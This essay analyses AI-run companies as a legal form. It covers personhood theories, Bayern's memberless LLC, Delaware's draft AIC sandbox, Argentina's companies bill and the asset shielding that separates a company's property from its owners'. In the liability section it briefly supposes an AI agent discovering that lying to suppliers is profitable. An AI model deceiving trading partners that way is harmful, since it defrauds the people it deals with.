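# AI agents as a new legal and economic form of organization: a comparison with corporations, limited liability and banking

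## Legal persons, companies and AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as paying, buying or signing, without a person approving each step. An AI-run company is one whose business an AI agent manages, whether or not people own it. Two recent legislative drafts would create a type of company designed for an AI agent to manage. Argentina's government sent one to Congress on 29 May 2026 as part of a wider companies bill, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The other is from Delaware, the US state where many American companies are incorporated, and the local news site Spotlight Delaware expected lawmakers to introduce it in 2027.

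Supporters do not find this very strange. A Fortune commentary (2026) in favour of the Delaware draft points out that people contested both the modern corporation and, later, the public benefit corporation (a business with a stated public purpose) before widely adopting them. Whether these precedents support the draft depends on what a company is and what role the software would have in it.

### What a legal person can do

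A company is created by registration, and the law then treats it as separate from the people who own and run it. Its owners, the shareholders, put in money and in return share the profits and elect the directors, who manage the business or choose the people who do. In a limited liability company, a looser form that rests largely on a contract called the operating agreement, the owners are called members and may appoint a manager instead of a board. The lease, inventory, bank balance and debts all belong to the company.

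A company is a legal person, meaning the law treats it as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Lawyers disagree about how much it takes to count as one. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor describe a "singularist" view, on which a single right or duty is enough, and a "cluster" view, on which a person holds a large set of capacities: owning property, making contracts, going to court and being held responsible for wrongs. On the singularist view, trees and rivers are persons wherever a statute protects them, which is not how most people use the word. The cluster view is more useful for comparing companies with software because it allows for an entity to have some of these capacities without the others.

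A legal person can have some rights and powers without having others. A child can own a house, and the law protects the child against injury, but a guardian has to sign the contracts and start the lawsuits. A company can sign and sue through its administrators, but it cannot marry, and EU law gives it no data protection rights. Courts also hear suits against ships, and in 1828 the US Supreme Court decided a suit against 422 casks of wine. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that such suits are only a device for reaching owners who are absent or unknown. The ship has no legal standing of its own. A thing can therefore be the defendant in a case without being a legal person, so making an AI system "suable" would not necessarily make it one.

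Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two grounds for personhood. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, but it makes companies persons because that is convenient, and it can dissolve them again. Whether an AI system thinks or feels might matter for the human kind of personhood, but not for the corporate kind, where the only issue is whether people are better off with the new entity than without it. There is a separate debate about rights for AI systems themselves.

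The rights that come with corporate personhood vary from country to country. Mark Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that opposes personhood for AI. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) calls corporate personhood "thin" because it covers property, contracts and lawsuits but not voting or free speech. This description is too simple for the United States, where companies do have constitutional speech rights. An American legislature that creates a new kind of company may therefore give it more rights than intended.

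A legislature would probably have to make AI agents legal persons. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest observes in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) that US law has never had a single definition of "person", and judges have some room to stretch the category. But Novelli and colleagues report an analysis by the legal scholar Nadia Banteka, which found that when American courts decide whether an artificial entity is a person, the condition they rely on most is a basis in statute (45%). The capacity to sue and be sued came next (15%), but that reasoning is circular because personhood confers that capacity.

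### AI agents in commerce

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe systems that take a general instruction, form a plan and enter into the transactions it requires. Their example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform, starting with $100,000. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could already use a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, which is most of what buying things online requires. By 2026 the Argentine attorney Pablo Serdán was describing agents that trade, make contracts and transfer money without help. In remarks published by the Buenos Aires Herald, Serdán added that these agents always exist inside a company with human owners.

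Lawyers used the word "agent" long before software engineers did. In law, an agent is someone, such as a sales representative, who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. Software does not gain this legal status just by being capable. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, and would expressly make its AI manager an agent of the company.

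AI agents also have no official identity. People have birth certificates, and a company must register before it can use a state's courts. Hadfield and Koh found no comparable system for AI agents, so a supplier who receives an order from one may have no register that shows who is responsible for it.

### One shop, four arrangements

Suppose an online shop sells phone chargers, and an AI agent picks its suppliers, sets the prices, pays the invoices and answers complaints. The agent switches to a cheaper supplier, and a charger from the new batch starts a fire in a rented flat. The charger belonged to a visitor, and the tenant, who never bought anything from the shop, wants compensation from somebody.

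Suppose first that the agent is a tool. Ana runs the shop in her own name and uses the agent much as she would use accounting software. She owns the chargers, she is the buyer when the agent places an order, and she is the person the tenant sues, with her savings at stake. A company whose human directors use an agent is in the same position as Ana. Hadfield and Koh consider making this arrangement law by requiring every agent that makes a contract to have a registered human or organization accountable for everything it does. But they note that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. The more general Ana's instructions, the less she can foresee what the agent will do.

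Ana could also form a company that she owns and the agent manages, called here a human-owned company. The company owns the chargers, the tenant sues the company, and Ana ordinarily loses no more than she invested, as has long been the case with human-run companies. The difference is that no human decided to change suppliers. The Delaware draft concerns this arrangement. An AIC would have exactly one member, either a human being or an ordinary Delaware business entity, and one AIC could not own another. The A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, also concerns this arrangement. It is a scholarly proposal for a registered company that humans own and AI systems run.

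Without Ana, the company has no owner. The agent still manages it, the company still owns the stock, and profits stay in the business because there is no one to pay them to. The tenant can claim against the company's bank balance. If the balance is too small, there is no owner whom a court might hold responsible, or who has a reason to close the shop before the next fire. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern and co-authors argued in 2017 that an operating agreement could, in theory, let software take legally recognised actions for a company, which would be a step towards ownerless companies without any new statute.

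Argentina's bill is harder to classify. According to BusinessDay, it would recognise a "non-human corporation" in which human involvement is optional, but would not make the AI itself a person. Reports tend not to distinguish between optional human involvement in management and optional human ownership. The Next Web (2026) reported that even the supposedly autonomous version would still need humans. If so, the proposed entity is closer to a human-owned company than the term "non-human corporation" suggests.

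In the last arrangement there is no company. The agent itself is a legal person, so it owns the chargers, holds the money and is the defendant when the tenant sues. The European Parliament floated this idea in 2017, and Hadfield and Koh discuss it as an alternative to the registered human. They note that it would require agents to have assets in their own name that a court could seize. It would also require a way of counting agents. Brakel's main objection is that an AI system can become thousands of near-identical copies overnight. A company has one entry in the register and is one defendant, however many copies of the software it runs. If the agent is the legal person, someone has to decide which copy sold the charger and whether the others share its debts.

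The Delaware draft slightly blurs the line between a human-owned company and an AI system as a legal person. It defines "person" to include an AI agent where the word refers to the manager, and it binds the agent to the operating agreement. The company and its owner may enforce that agreement, but the draft gives the agent no right to do so. A single duty would be enough to make the agent a legal person on the singularist view, but on the cluster view it is far from being one, since it owns nothing and cannot sue.

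### From trustees to electronic persons

Legal writing on the subject goes back to the early 1980s, but later authors start from Lawrence Solum's "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992). According to Novelli and colleagues, Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another's benefit. Solum preferred this practical question to asking whether machines can think. One objection was that a trustee must answer for negligence, and although an AI system could buy insurance, it was unclear how else it could be held responsible. The other was that a trustee must exercise judgment when something unforeseen happens, which the software of 1992 could not do.

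The two objections have aged differently. The one about judgment was an objection to the technology of its day, and it has lost much of its force now that software plans and trades by itself. Better software does nothing for the one about responsibility. (Solum's other thought experiment, an AI system claiming constitutional rights, belongs to the debate about what such systems might deserve.)

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study six possible responses to harm caused by robots. The last was to create a legal status "in the long run", so that the most sophisticated robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament also stated that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

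Electronic persons received almost all the attention, though the other five options were arguably more interesting. They included compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for makers and owners who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund and showing the limits of its liability. Together, these would have given the tenant in the burnt flat much of the protection that a well-regulated company offers an injured stranger, without creating a new legal person.

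In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics responded with an open letter calling the new status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories, according to Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog (2018). The signatories argued that a robot with a status modelled on human beings would acquire rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. They also rejected a status modelled on companies, because such a legal person assumes there are human beings behind it "to represent it and direct" it, in the rough translation given by UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*

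The second argument describes companies as they have existed so far, and a legislature could change that, but the argument does identify what would change. Under the Delaware draft, a human being or an ordinary company would still own the AIC, while software would direct it. The signatories' objection therefore applies to half of the Delaware design, the direction by software, and to nearly all of the design of a company without an owner.

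Novelli and colleagues cite other critics of personhood: Joanna Bryson and co-authors, who argue that it could shield manufacturers from responsibility for their own systems, and Simon Chesterman, who thinks the gaps in accountability were overstated. An expert group appointed by the Commission also opposed personhood. It preferred strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for high-risk systems, together with compulsory insurance.

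The European Parliament then changed its position. In October 2020 it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution declares legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, on the grounds that harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It adds that where opaque software makes it hard to identify the person responsible, the law can hold liable everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk. Later EU law has continued to treat AI as a product.

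### Contested, then adopted

The 2026 proposals revive the idea through company law, and their best argument concerns the assets available to claimants. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a statement of 18 June from the Office of the President of Argentina, President Javier Milei responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned against companies with no human behind them. Milei argues that personhood lets an organization have a net worth that claimants can reach. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he says, identifiable assets are even more necessary. He would rather have a claim on those assets than "no protection at all".

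Without a company, though, the tenant usually still has some protection. When the agent is Ana's tool, the tenant has a claim against Ana. A company helps the tenant where no solvent human would otherwise have to pay, and it hurts where one would, unless the law demands something in exchange for protecting the owner. Lawmakers have often made such demands, which the phrase "contested, then widely adopted" leaves out. People also contested electronic persons, and the Parliament dropped them. Brakel notes that it took centuries "to refine and constrain" the corporate form that eventually won acceptance.

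To judge AI agents as a form of organization, we need to know which safeguards made earlier forms tolerable, and which of those safeguards relied, perhaps without anyone noticing, on a manager who cannot be copied and can go to prison. The fact that earlier forms survived their critics does little to settle whether AI agents would be tolerable too.

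## Companies that software can run: present law and two bills

Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a small experimental shop in San Francisco. According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), Luna decides on stock and prices, hires the staff and writes monthly updates for the shop's blog. The shop opened even though no US state has a statute on AI-run companies. An ordinary company can let software make its decisions, and these count as the company's own because the humans in charge have chosen to accept them. The legal difficulty starts when a company has no humans to accept the software's decisions.

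### An operating agreement that follows an algorithm

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing law can accommodate even that. Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, so software cannot serve on the board. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, because its operating agreement can settle almost everything about how it acts. Contracts routinely make legal consequences depend on outside facts, such as a share price or a meter reading. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can do the same with an algorithm's output, by providing that the company will take whatever action the output specifies. The algorithm does not have to be the company's manager in law, or a legal person of any kind, because the company itself does the buying, selling and suing.

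That is enough to put software in charge of a company that Ana, the shop owner from the earlier example, still owns. Bayern also describes a way to remove Ana. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the algorithm, and then withdraws. The company now has no members, and the algorithm goes on directing it. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, a company normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern points out that this rule is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change, so Ana can override it in the agreement before she leaves.

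Critics have mostly attacked this last step. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), doubted that courts would read LLC statutes as Bayern does. The provisions on companies without members seem meant to cover a gap, such as after a sole member dies, and reading them as permission for a company never to have a member again is a stretch. The operating agreement is also a problem because it is an agreement of the members. Once Ana has gone, nobody is left to amend it or to complain if the algorithm departs from it.

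In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts that Bayern's method works and is alarmed by it. LoPucki thought that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that a company could move if its home state objected. On this view, criminal businesses have the most to gain from having no human controller.

Bayern seems right about the modest version of the argument, in which a human owner stays and the agreement gives effect to the software's choices. The version without members depends on a court reading the statute very literally even though the result would look strange, so putting much money into a company on that basis would be unwise.

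In 2023 Daniel Gervais and John Nay took up the idea in a *Science* essay, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law". They argued for giving AI systems a legal form instead of trying to ban them, so that claimants and regulators would have an entity to act against. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, summarizes the essay's legal claim that several states have no law that "clearly prevents" software from running a company by itself. But the lack of a clear prohibition is poor evidence that the law permits this, which is what a lawyer advising an investor would want to know.

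Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who co-wrote the commentary, is Delaware's Secretary of State and registers its companies. In Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, she thought that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC at present, because the rules require a human at various points. This is compatible with Bayern's method, in which a human forms the company and only afterwards hands it over to software.

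### Blockchain organizations

Some legislatures have written statutes for organizations that act partly through code. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group of people who pool money and usually vote with digital tokens on how to use it. Programs on a blockchain, called smart contracts, carry out the results. Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs in 2021. As first enacted, its statute let founders choose management by members or by algorithm, but it allowed algorithmic management only if someone could still update the smart contracts. A Wyoming DAO must identify itself as one in its name, and it dissolves if it takes no action for a year. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO act in 2022, and Vermont, Tennessee and Utah also have statutes for blockchain-based companies.

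These laws are weaker precedents for an AI-run company than they appear. In a typical DAO, humans make the decisions by voting, and the software counts the votes and moves money accordingly. *The human-optional corporation*, on the website Mentat, observes that both the Wyoming and the Marshall Islands arrangements assume a human is involved at some point. Wyoming's "management by algorithm" referred to rules that people had written in advance, which does not describe an AI agent that picks its own suppliers.

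US courts have meanwhile heard claims against DAOs that never registered. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost cryptocurrency in a hack sued the organization and people connected with it. A federal court in San Diego let the case proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership and the holders of its voting tokens were partners. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a federal court in San Francisco allowed a similar claim against a DAO and three of its large investors. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so under this theory each could owe the whole loss. Both judges ruled early in the litigation and decided only that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could describe a partnership.

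In a third case, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO. The court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that a regulator could sue, and entered a default judgment against it in 2023 after nobody appeared to defend it.

People who run a business through software thus remain liable for it unless they register a company. If they don't, courts look for people who share in the business and may treat them as partners. This works reasonably well as long as such people exist. A partnership needs at least two co-owners, so if Ana runs an agent alone, she is a sole trader using a tool. If an agent trades with money that no human has any claim to, a court will find no partners.

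### Bans on AI personhood

At least three US states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota added a similar exclusion to its definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies and courts from granting or recognizing legal personhood for a longer list of things that includes plants, bodies of water and the weather. Judging by these lists, the legislators were at least as worried about giving rights to nature as about giving them to AI.

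None of these bans clearly applies to an ordinary company managed by software. In Bayern's arrangement, the LLC is the legal person, as it would be with a human manager, and the software is something the LLC uses. An Idaho court could enforce the company's contracts without granting the software personhood. Utah passed its DAO statute the year before its ban, so its legislators presumably saw no conflict between them.

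Delaware's proposed AIC might be slightly more exposed in these states, because the draft counts the AI agent as a "person" in its role as manager. A defendant in Utah could argue that enforcing an AIC's contract means recognizing the agent as a person. But the contract belongs to the company, so a court could enforce it without deciding the manager's legal status.

To stop software from managing companies, a legislature would have to pass a law on who may manage them. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, and would also deny them personhood.

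### Getting into Delaware's sandbox

Delaware is considering the reverse in a House of Representatives draft of 2 June 2026. The first half sets up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can waive some rules for the participants. The second half is an Artificial Intelligence Company Act, which defines the new entity and is subject in every respect to the sandbox provisions.

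A committee of ten voting members decides which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two other members. The governor appoints four, two of them lawyers and two with experience in AI. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of its AI Commission hold the remaining seats or send someone in their place. Four legislators attend without a vote. The Secretary of State has ten business days to review an application and make a recommendation. The committee normally decides within 30 days of filing but can take another 30.

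Applicants must describe the risks to the public and to trading partners, and explain how they would wind the test down if it went wrong. They must also swear that they are technically able to terminate the AI agent. They can ask for exemptions from state laws, regulations and licensing requirements, but the agency that administers a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection law still apply in full. No one seems to know what exemptions applicants will want. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI committee, told Spotlight Delaware that "we'll find out when people apply".

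The two halves differ on who can be an AIC's single member. The company act allows a human being or a Delaware business entity, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it that way. But only an entity can apply to the sandbox, the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals, and the successful applicant must itself become the member. Ana would therefore have to form an ordinary company first to own the AIC, which would put a second layer of limited liability between her and anyone the AIC injures.

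An AIC's trading partners, which the draft calls counterparties, must also be entities, and a participant may test its product only with them. Read literally, this rule would let the AIC sell phone chargers to a chain of shops but not to a member of the public. That would make the trial much safer but much less informative about ordinary retail business. The rule may be a drafting mistake, since the draft refers elsewhere to complaints about consumer protection.

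### How an AIC would work

Once admitted, the member files a certificate that names the AIC, its owner and its registered agent (a local office that accepts legal papers) and describes the company's purpose. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. The company may have any lawful purpose except banking.

The AI agent manages the business and must follow the operating agreement. The agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training, which the member can change without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business, personally or through its own staff, and appoint another agent within 30 days. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which in an ordinary company fall mainly on directors and managers. The agent has no equivalent duty beyond complying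 with the agreement and the act.

An AIC also dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this rule. For AICs, the rule closes the gap in the model LLC statute that Bayern's memberless company depends on, so an AIC cannot own itself.

The capital test has five parts, and an AIC must pass all of them to count as "adequately capitalized":

- it can continue as a going concern
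- it has enough capital for the business it is in
- it can pay its debts as they fall due
- its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount
- it holds at least that minimum in cash or near-cash

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $50,000, an AIC with debts and possible claims of $200,000 would need more than $250,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash. Whether the test would protect the people an AIC might harm depends mostly on the minimum and on how anyone values the possible claims. An AIC may not pay money out to its member if doing so would make it fail the test.

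The agent must document every action in a signed record, and the signature may be electronic. Participants must keep their records for two years after leaving the sandbox.

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, which makes them awkward to apply to software. The draft uses presumptions, so a supplier alleging fraud would not have to prove what happened inside a neural network. It treats the agent and the AIC as knowing any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended each of its acts and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

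The presumption about knowledge may go too far, because a system trained on a large share of everything published can derive facts that no human manager in the same trade would think to look up. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut either presumption.

Public descriptions of the draft differ from its text on who can start a lawsuit. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction", and the draft's principal author told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits. Under the draft itself, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, though an agent could presumably still prepare the case.

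### The owner's shield and its exceptions

Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member, which is the ordinary rule for an LLC. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act in question, the draft also blocks two arguments that claimants often use to hold a parent company liable: that the subsidiary was only the owner's instrument, and that it acted as the owner's agent.

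However well funded the AIC is, the member is liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew or should have known fell outside the stated purpose. The definition of "willful" is unusually broad and covers someone who should have known that the conduct was of a kind the law prohibits.

Both exceptions depend on what the member did or knew. Suppose the agent discovers on its own that lying to suppliers is profitable. The presumption of intent would help a supplier prove fraud against the AIC, but it would not show that the member used the AIC to commit fraud. If the AIC's money runs out, the supplier needs some other way to hold the member liable.

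The capital rules may provide one. The member must make any further contributions needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty on its behalf. If a fire led to a $2 million judgment against an AIC with $300,000, the AIC would fail the capital test. The member would then appear to owe it the difference, and the injured party would appear to be able to collect. On this reading, the shield would protect the member from very little, because any large unpaid claim is also a shortage of capital.

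The drafters probably did not intend this, since they describe the AIC's debts as solely its own, and its principal author compares it with any other LLC. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, perhaps by limiting the duty to shortages that arise in the normal course of trade, but the text contains no such limit. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list failure to capitalize the company as an exception to the liability shield but do not explain how far the exception extends.

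Even on a generous reading, a claimant can recover from the member only what the member has, and in the sandbox the member is another company. The committee must see proof that the applicant is adequately funded when it applies, but the draft does not expressly require the applicant to remain adequately funded.

### Disclosure, supervision and expiry

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose its owner's name and registration number and that the owner has a liability shield. It must also state that Delaware does not endorse the product, when the test will end, and where to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead with the transaction accepts that disputes can be heard only in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which decides cases without a jury.

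A person whose flat burns down gets none of these warnings, because they never dealt with the AIC. They might still have to bring their case in the Court of Chancery, because the draft gives that court exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute "in connection with" a sandbox transaction, and the sale of a faulty charger is arguably such a transaction.

The Secretary of State can suspend or expel a participant immediately, and can order the AIC dissolved, on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the law or is about to. Harm to the interests of the state or its residents is also sufficient grounds. The participant can appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. The draft exempts the committee's decisions, including those on admission, from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act and bars any other appeal. A creditor, the Attorney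 General or the Secretary of State can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacks capital, has had no agent for 30 days, acts outside its purpose or breaks the law.

These are strong powers for officials who want to stop something quickly, but they offer little to an outsider who thinks the committee should never have admitted a company. The certificate of formation is public, so anyone can learn who owns an AIC and what business it is in. However, records that participants submit to the committee, including any periodic reports on how the tests are going, are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Officials may share them with other regulators, auditors and grand juries. Quinn identifies the exemption as the plan's main transparency problem. Some confidentiality is normal in a sandbox, since companies will not hand over commercial secrets if competitors can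 read them, but here it also covers the evidence the public would need to judge the trial.

The committee must publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test. The sandbox can open up to six months after enactment and lasts 30 months, and each participant has at most 24 months for its test. The whole act expires 36 months after enactment. If the sandbox opens as late as the draft allows and a test runs to the sandbox's last day, the duty to report could expire before the report is due. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators "a full record" on which to decide what comes next, and a simple amendment to the draft would ensure that they get one.

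The draft also has no provision for AICs that still exist on the expiry date. Participants must arrange for someone to carry out their continuing obligations, but claims against a dissolved AIC can surface up to three years after it publishes notice of its dissolution, when the act governing them may no longer be in force.

Another clause lets the committee make agreements with other states and countries under which entities authorized there count as sandbox participants in Delaware. An AI-run company formed abroad under looser rules might enter the sandbox this way, on whatever terms the agreement set.

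### Who wrote the draft, and who objects

Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution to develop an AI sandbox in July 2025, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). Delaware's AI Commission then chose corporate governance as the first subject. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to an ordinary one). Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox. The principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards Layton and Finger, according to Spotlight Delaware.

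Norm Ai's role is less clear. Nay founded the company, which sells legal compliance software, and the Fortune commentary describes it as the leader of a public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry to take part. The commentary first appeared on 13 July 2026 under the title *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The next day's version left the company out of the headline but still described its role in the text. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that the plan's public advocates were the official who would run it and the founder of a firm that helped to design it. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reported that the Delaware Department of State declined to say whether the state was paying Norm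 Ai or what written agreements existed between them. Specialists with an interest in the result write a good deal of company law, so none of this makes the draft a bad one. But Norm Ai could profit if AICs become common and need compliance software, and legislators should know the terms of the partnership before they vote.

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that Delaware can either supervise them or lose them to other jurisdictions. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if no American state accommodates it. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state "would be irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies register there. Company taxes and fees supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, more than $2 billion a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez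 told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "a really huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax.

Callahan argued that agents already trade and nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. Callahan's example was Morgan Stanley, which lets AI agents use stock trading platforms. It is a poor example, because whoever owns the account is a party to the trade and is responsible for it. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the aim was to define where liability falls, and denied trying to shield anyone from it. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part. The draft both gives claimants a definite company to sue and, in most cases, stops them from suing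 its owner.

Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects more broadly that Delaware has no overall plan for the fallout from AI-governed companies. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker of the University of California, Berkeley, finds the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped. Whether the shield is too generous depends on how a court would read the duty to top up capital. Baker's criticism of the justification is hard to dispute, because supporters have explained at length why AI agents need a legal identity but have said much less about why their owners need more protection than an ordinary LLC gives them.

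On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer to ask for documents. Comer wanted details of any safety assessments and of the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill, and Quinn was still linking to the June draft. Lawmakers return in January 2027 and could take it up then. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

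### Argentina's bill

Argentina's bill of 29 May 2026 covers company law as a whole, including rules for AI-run companies. These companies would be labeled "Automatizada" (automated), which would serve roughly the same purpose for suppliers as the AIC abbreviation would in Delaware. Each company would be liable for its obligations with its own assets.

According to Mentat, President Milei's article in the *Financial Times* proposed something more radical, a company that AI agents or robots run entirely and that needs no human shareholder, owner or director. This appears to conflict with The Next Web's report that the company would still need humans. A president writing for foreign investors has reasons to make a bill sound bold. His article has no legal force, so the enacted text will govern if the two differ.

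Argentina's present companies law gives people harmed by a company two ways to hold a human being liable. Article 59 makes administrators personally liable, without limit, for damage they cause by failing in their duties of loyalty and diligence. Article 54 lets a court hold shareholders or controllers responsible when they use a company to break the law or to defeat other people's rights. If a company has human shareholders and an AI manager, a claimant can still use Article 54, but there is no human manager to hold liable under Article 59. In the company Milei describes, neither article provides a human to hold liable unless a court finds someone who controls the company from outside. Otherwise, a claimant can recover only from the company's assets. Milei relied on those assets in answering the historian Harari, whose concern was punishment, but they will satisfy a claimant only if the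 company has enough of them when the claim is made.

The bill needs approval from both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. Until it passes, existing law governs Argentine companies, and no company can register the proposed label "Automatizada".

| | Delaware draft (2 June 2026) | Argentine bill (29 May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Published draft, not introduced as of 19 November 2026 | Government bill sent to Congress |
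| Setting | Temporary sandbox, with admission by a committee | Reform of the general companies law |
| Label | "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC" | "Automatizada" |
| Owner | Exactly one; only a Delaware entity can apply to the sandbox | None needed in Milei's description; press reports say the company would still need humans |
| Manager | AI agent, with the member stepping in if there is none | AI system, with human involvement optional |
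| Is the AI system a legal person? | Counted as a "person" only in its role as manager; cannot own property | No, according to BusinessDay |
| Who pays the company's debts | The company; the member in cases of fraud, willful illegality or business outside the stated purpose, and possibly through its duty to top up capital | The company, from its own assets |
| Next step | Introduction, then three-fifths of each house | Approval by both chambers |

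## Separate property and long life: the chartered company and its controls

Under both bills, someone with a claim against an AI-run company seeks payment first from the company's own assets. Those assets are worth little to the claimant if the owner's private creditors can take them first. Company law deals with this through asset partitioning, which legally separates a company's property from its owners' property, so that the company's creditors have first claim on the company's property and the owners' private creditors have first claim on the owners' property.

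### Who may seize what

Suppose Ana takes on a partner, Ben, and they own the charger shop equally. The shop has $100,000 of stock and owes a supplier $60,000. Ana also owes a bank $70,000 on a personal loan, and her only asset is her half of the shop.

If the law did not separate the shop from its owners, half the stock would be Ana's, and the bank would have as good a claim to it as the supplier did. If the bank took $50,000 of chargers first, the rest would not cover the supplier's bill.

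A basic partnership pays the supplier first. The supplier takes $60,000, and the bank can claim Ana's half of the remaining $40,000. This protects the supplier but not the shop, which may have to close to pay the bank its $20,000.

A corporation prevents that too. The bank can take Ana's shares and sell them or collect the dividends, but it cannot make the shop sell its chargers. Ana also cannot withdraw her half whenever she likes.

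In *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006), Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire call this protection "entity shielding". They consider it more important than limited liability, which works in the other direction by protecting Ana's house from the supplier. They argue that businesses have prospered without limited liability, but that hardly any significant modern enterprise has lacked entity shielding.

Protecting a shop's stock from its owners' private lenders also needs special rules of law, made by a legislature or by courts. Limited liability often does not, because a shop can write into its own contracts that suppliers may not pursue the owners. To protect the stock by contract, Ana would have to persuade each of her private lenders to give up any claim to it. They would charge her more, and she alone would pay the extra, while her co-owner Ben shared the benefit. She would be tempted not to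 ask them, and Ben could not easily check whether she had.

An AI agent cannot get around this with code. If Ana keeps the shop's money in a digital wallet that only the agent can open, her bank may find it hard to reach, but the money is still hers and a court can order her to hand it over. An agent's business therefore needs a legal form if its assets are to be reliably separate, as supporters of AI-run companies argue. But an ordinary limited liability company already provides one, so this is a weak argument for a new type.

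A company with no owner would have even stronger protection for its assets, since there would be no owner's personal creditors to claim them. Hansmann and colleagues call this "complete" shielding and find it today in charitable trusts and nonprofit corporations, which may not distribute profits to private owners. Nobody has attached that condition to Milei's "non-human corporation".

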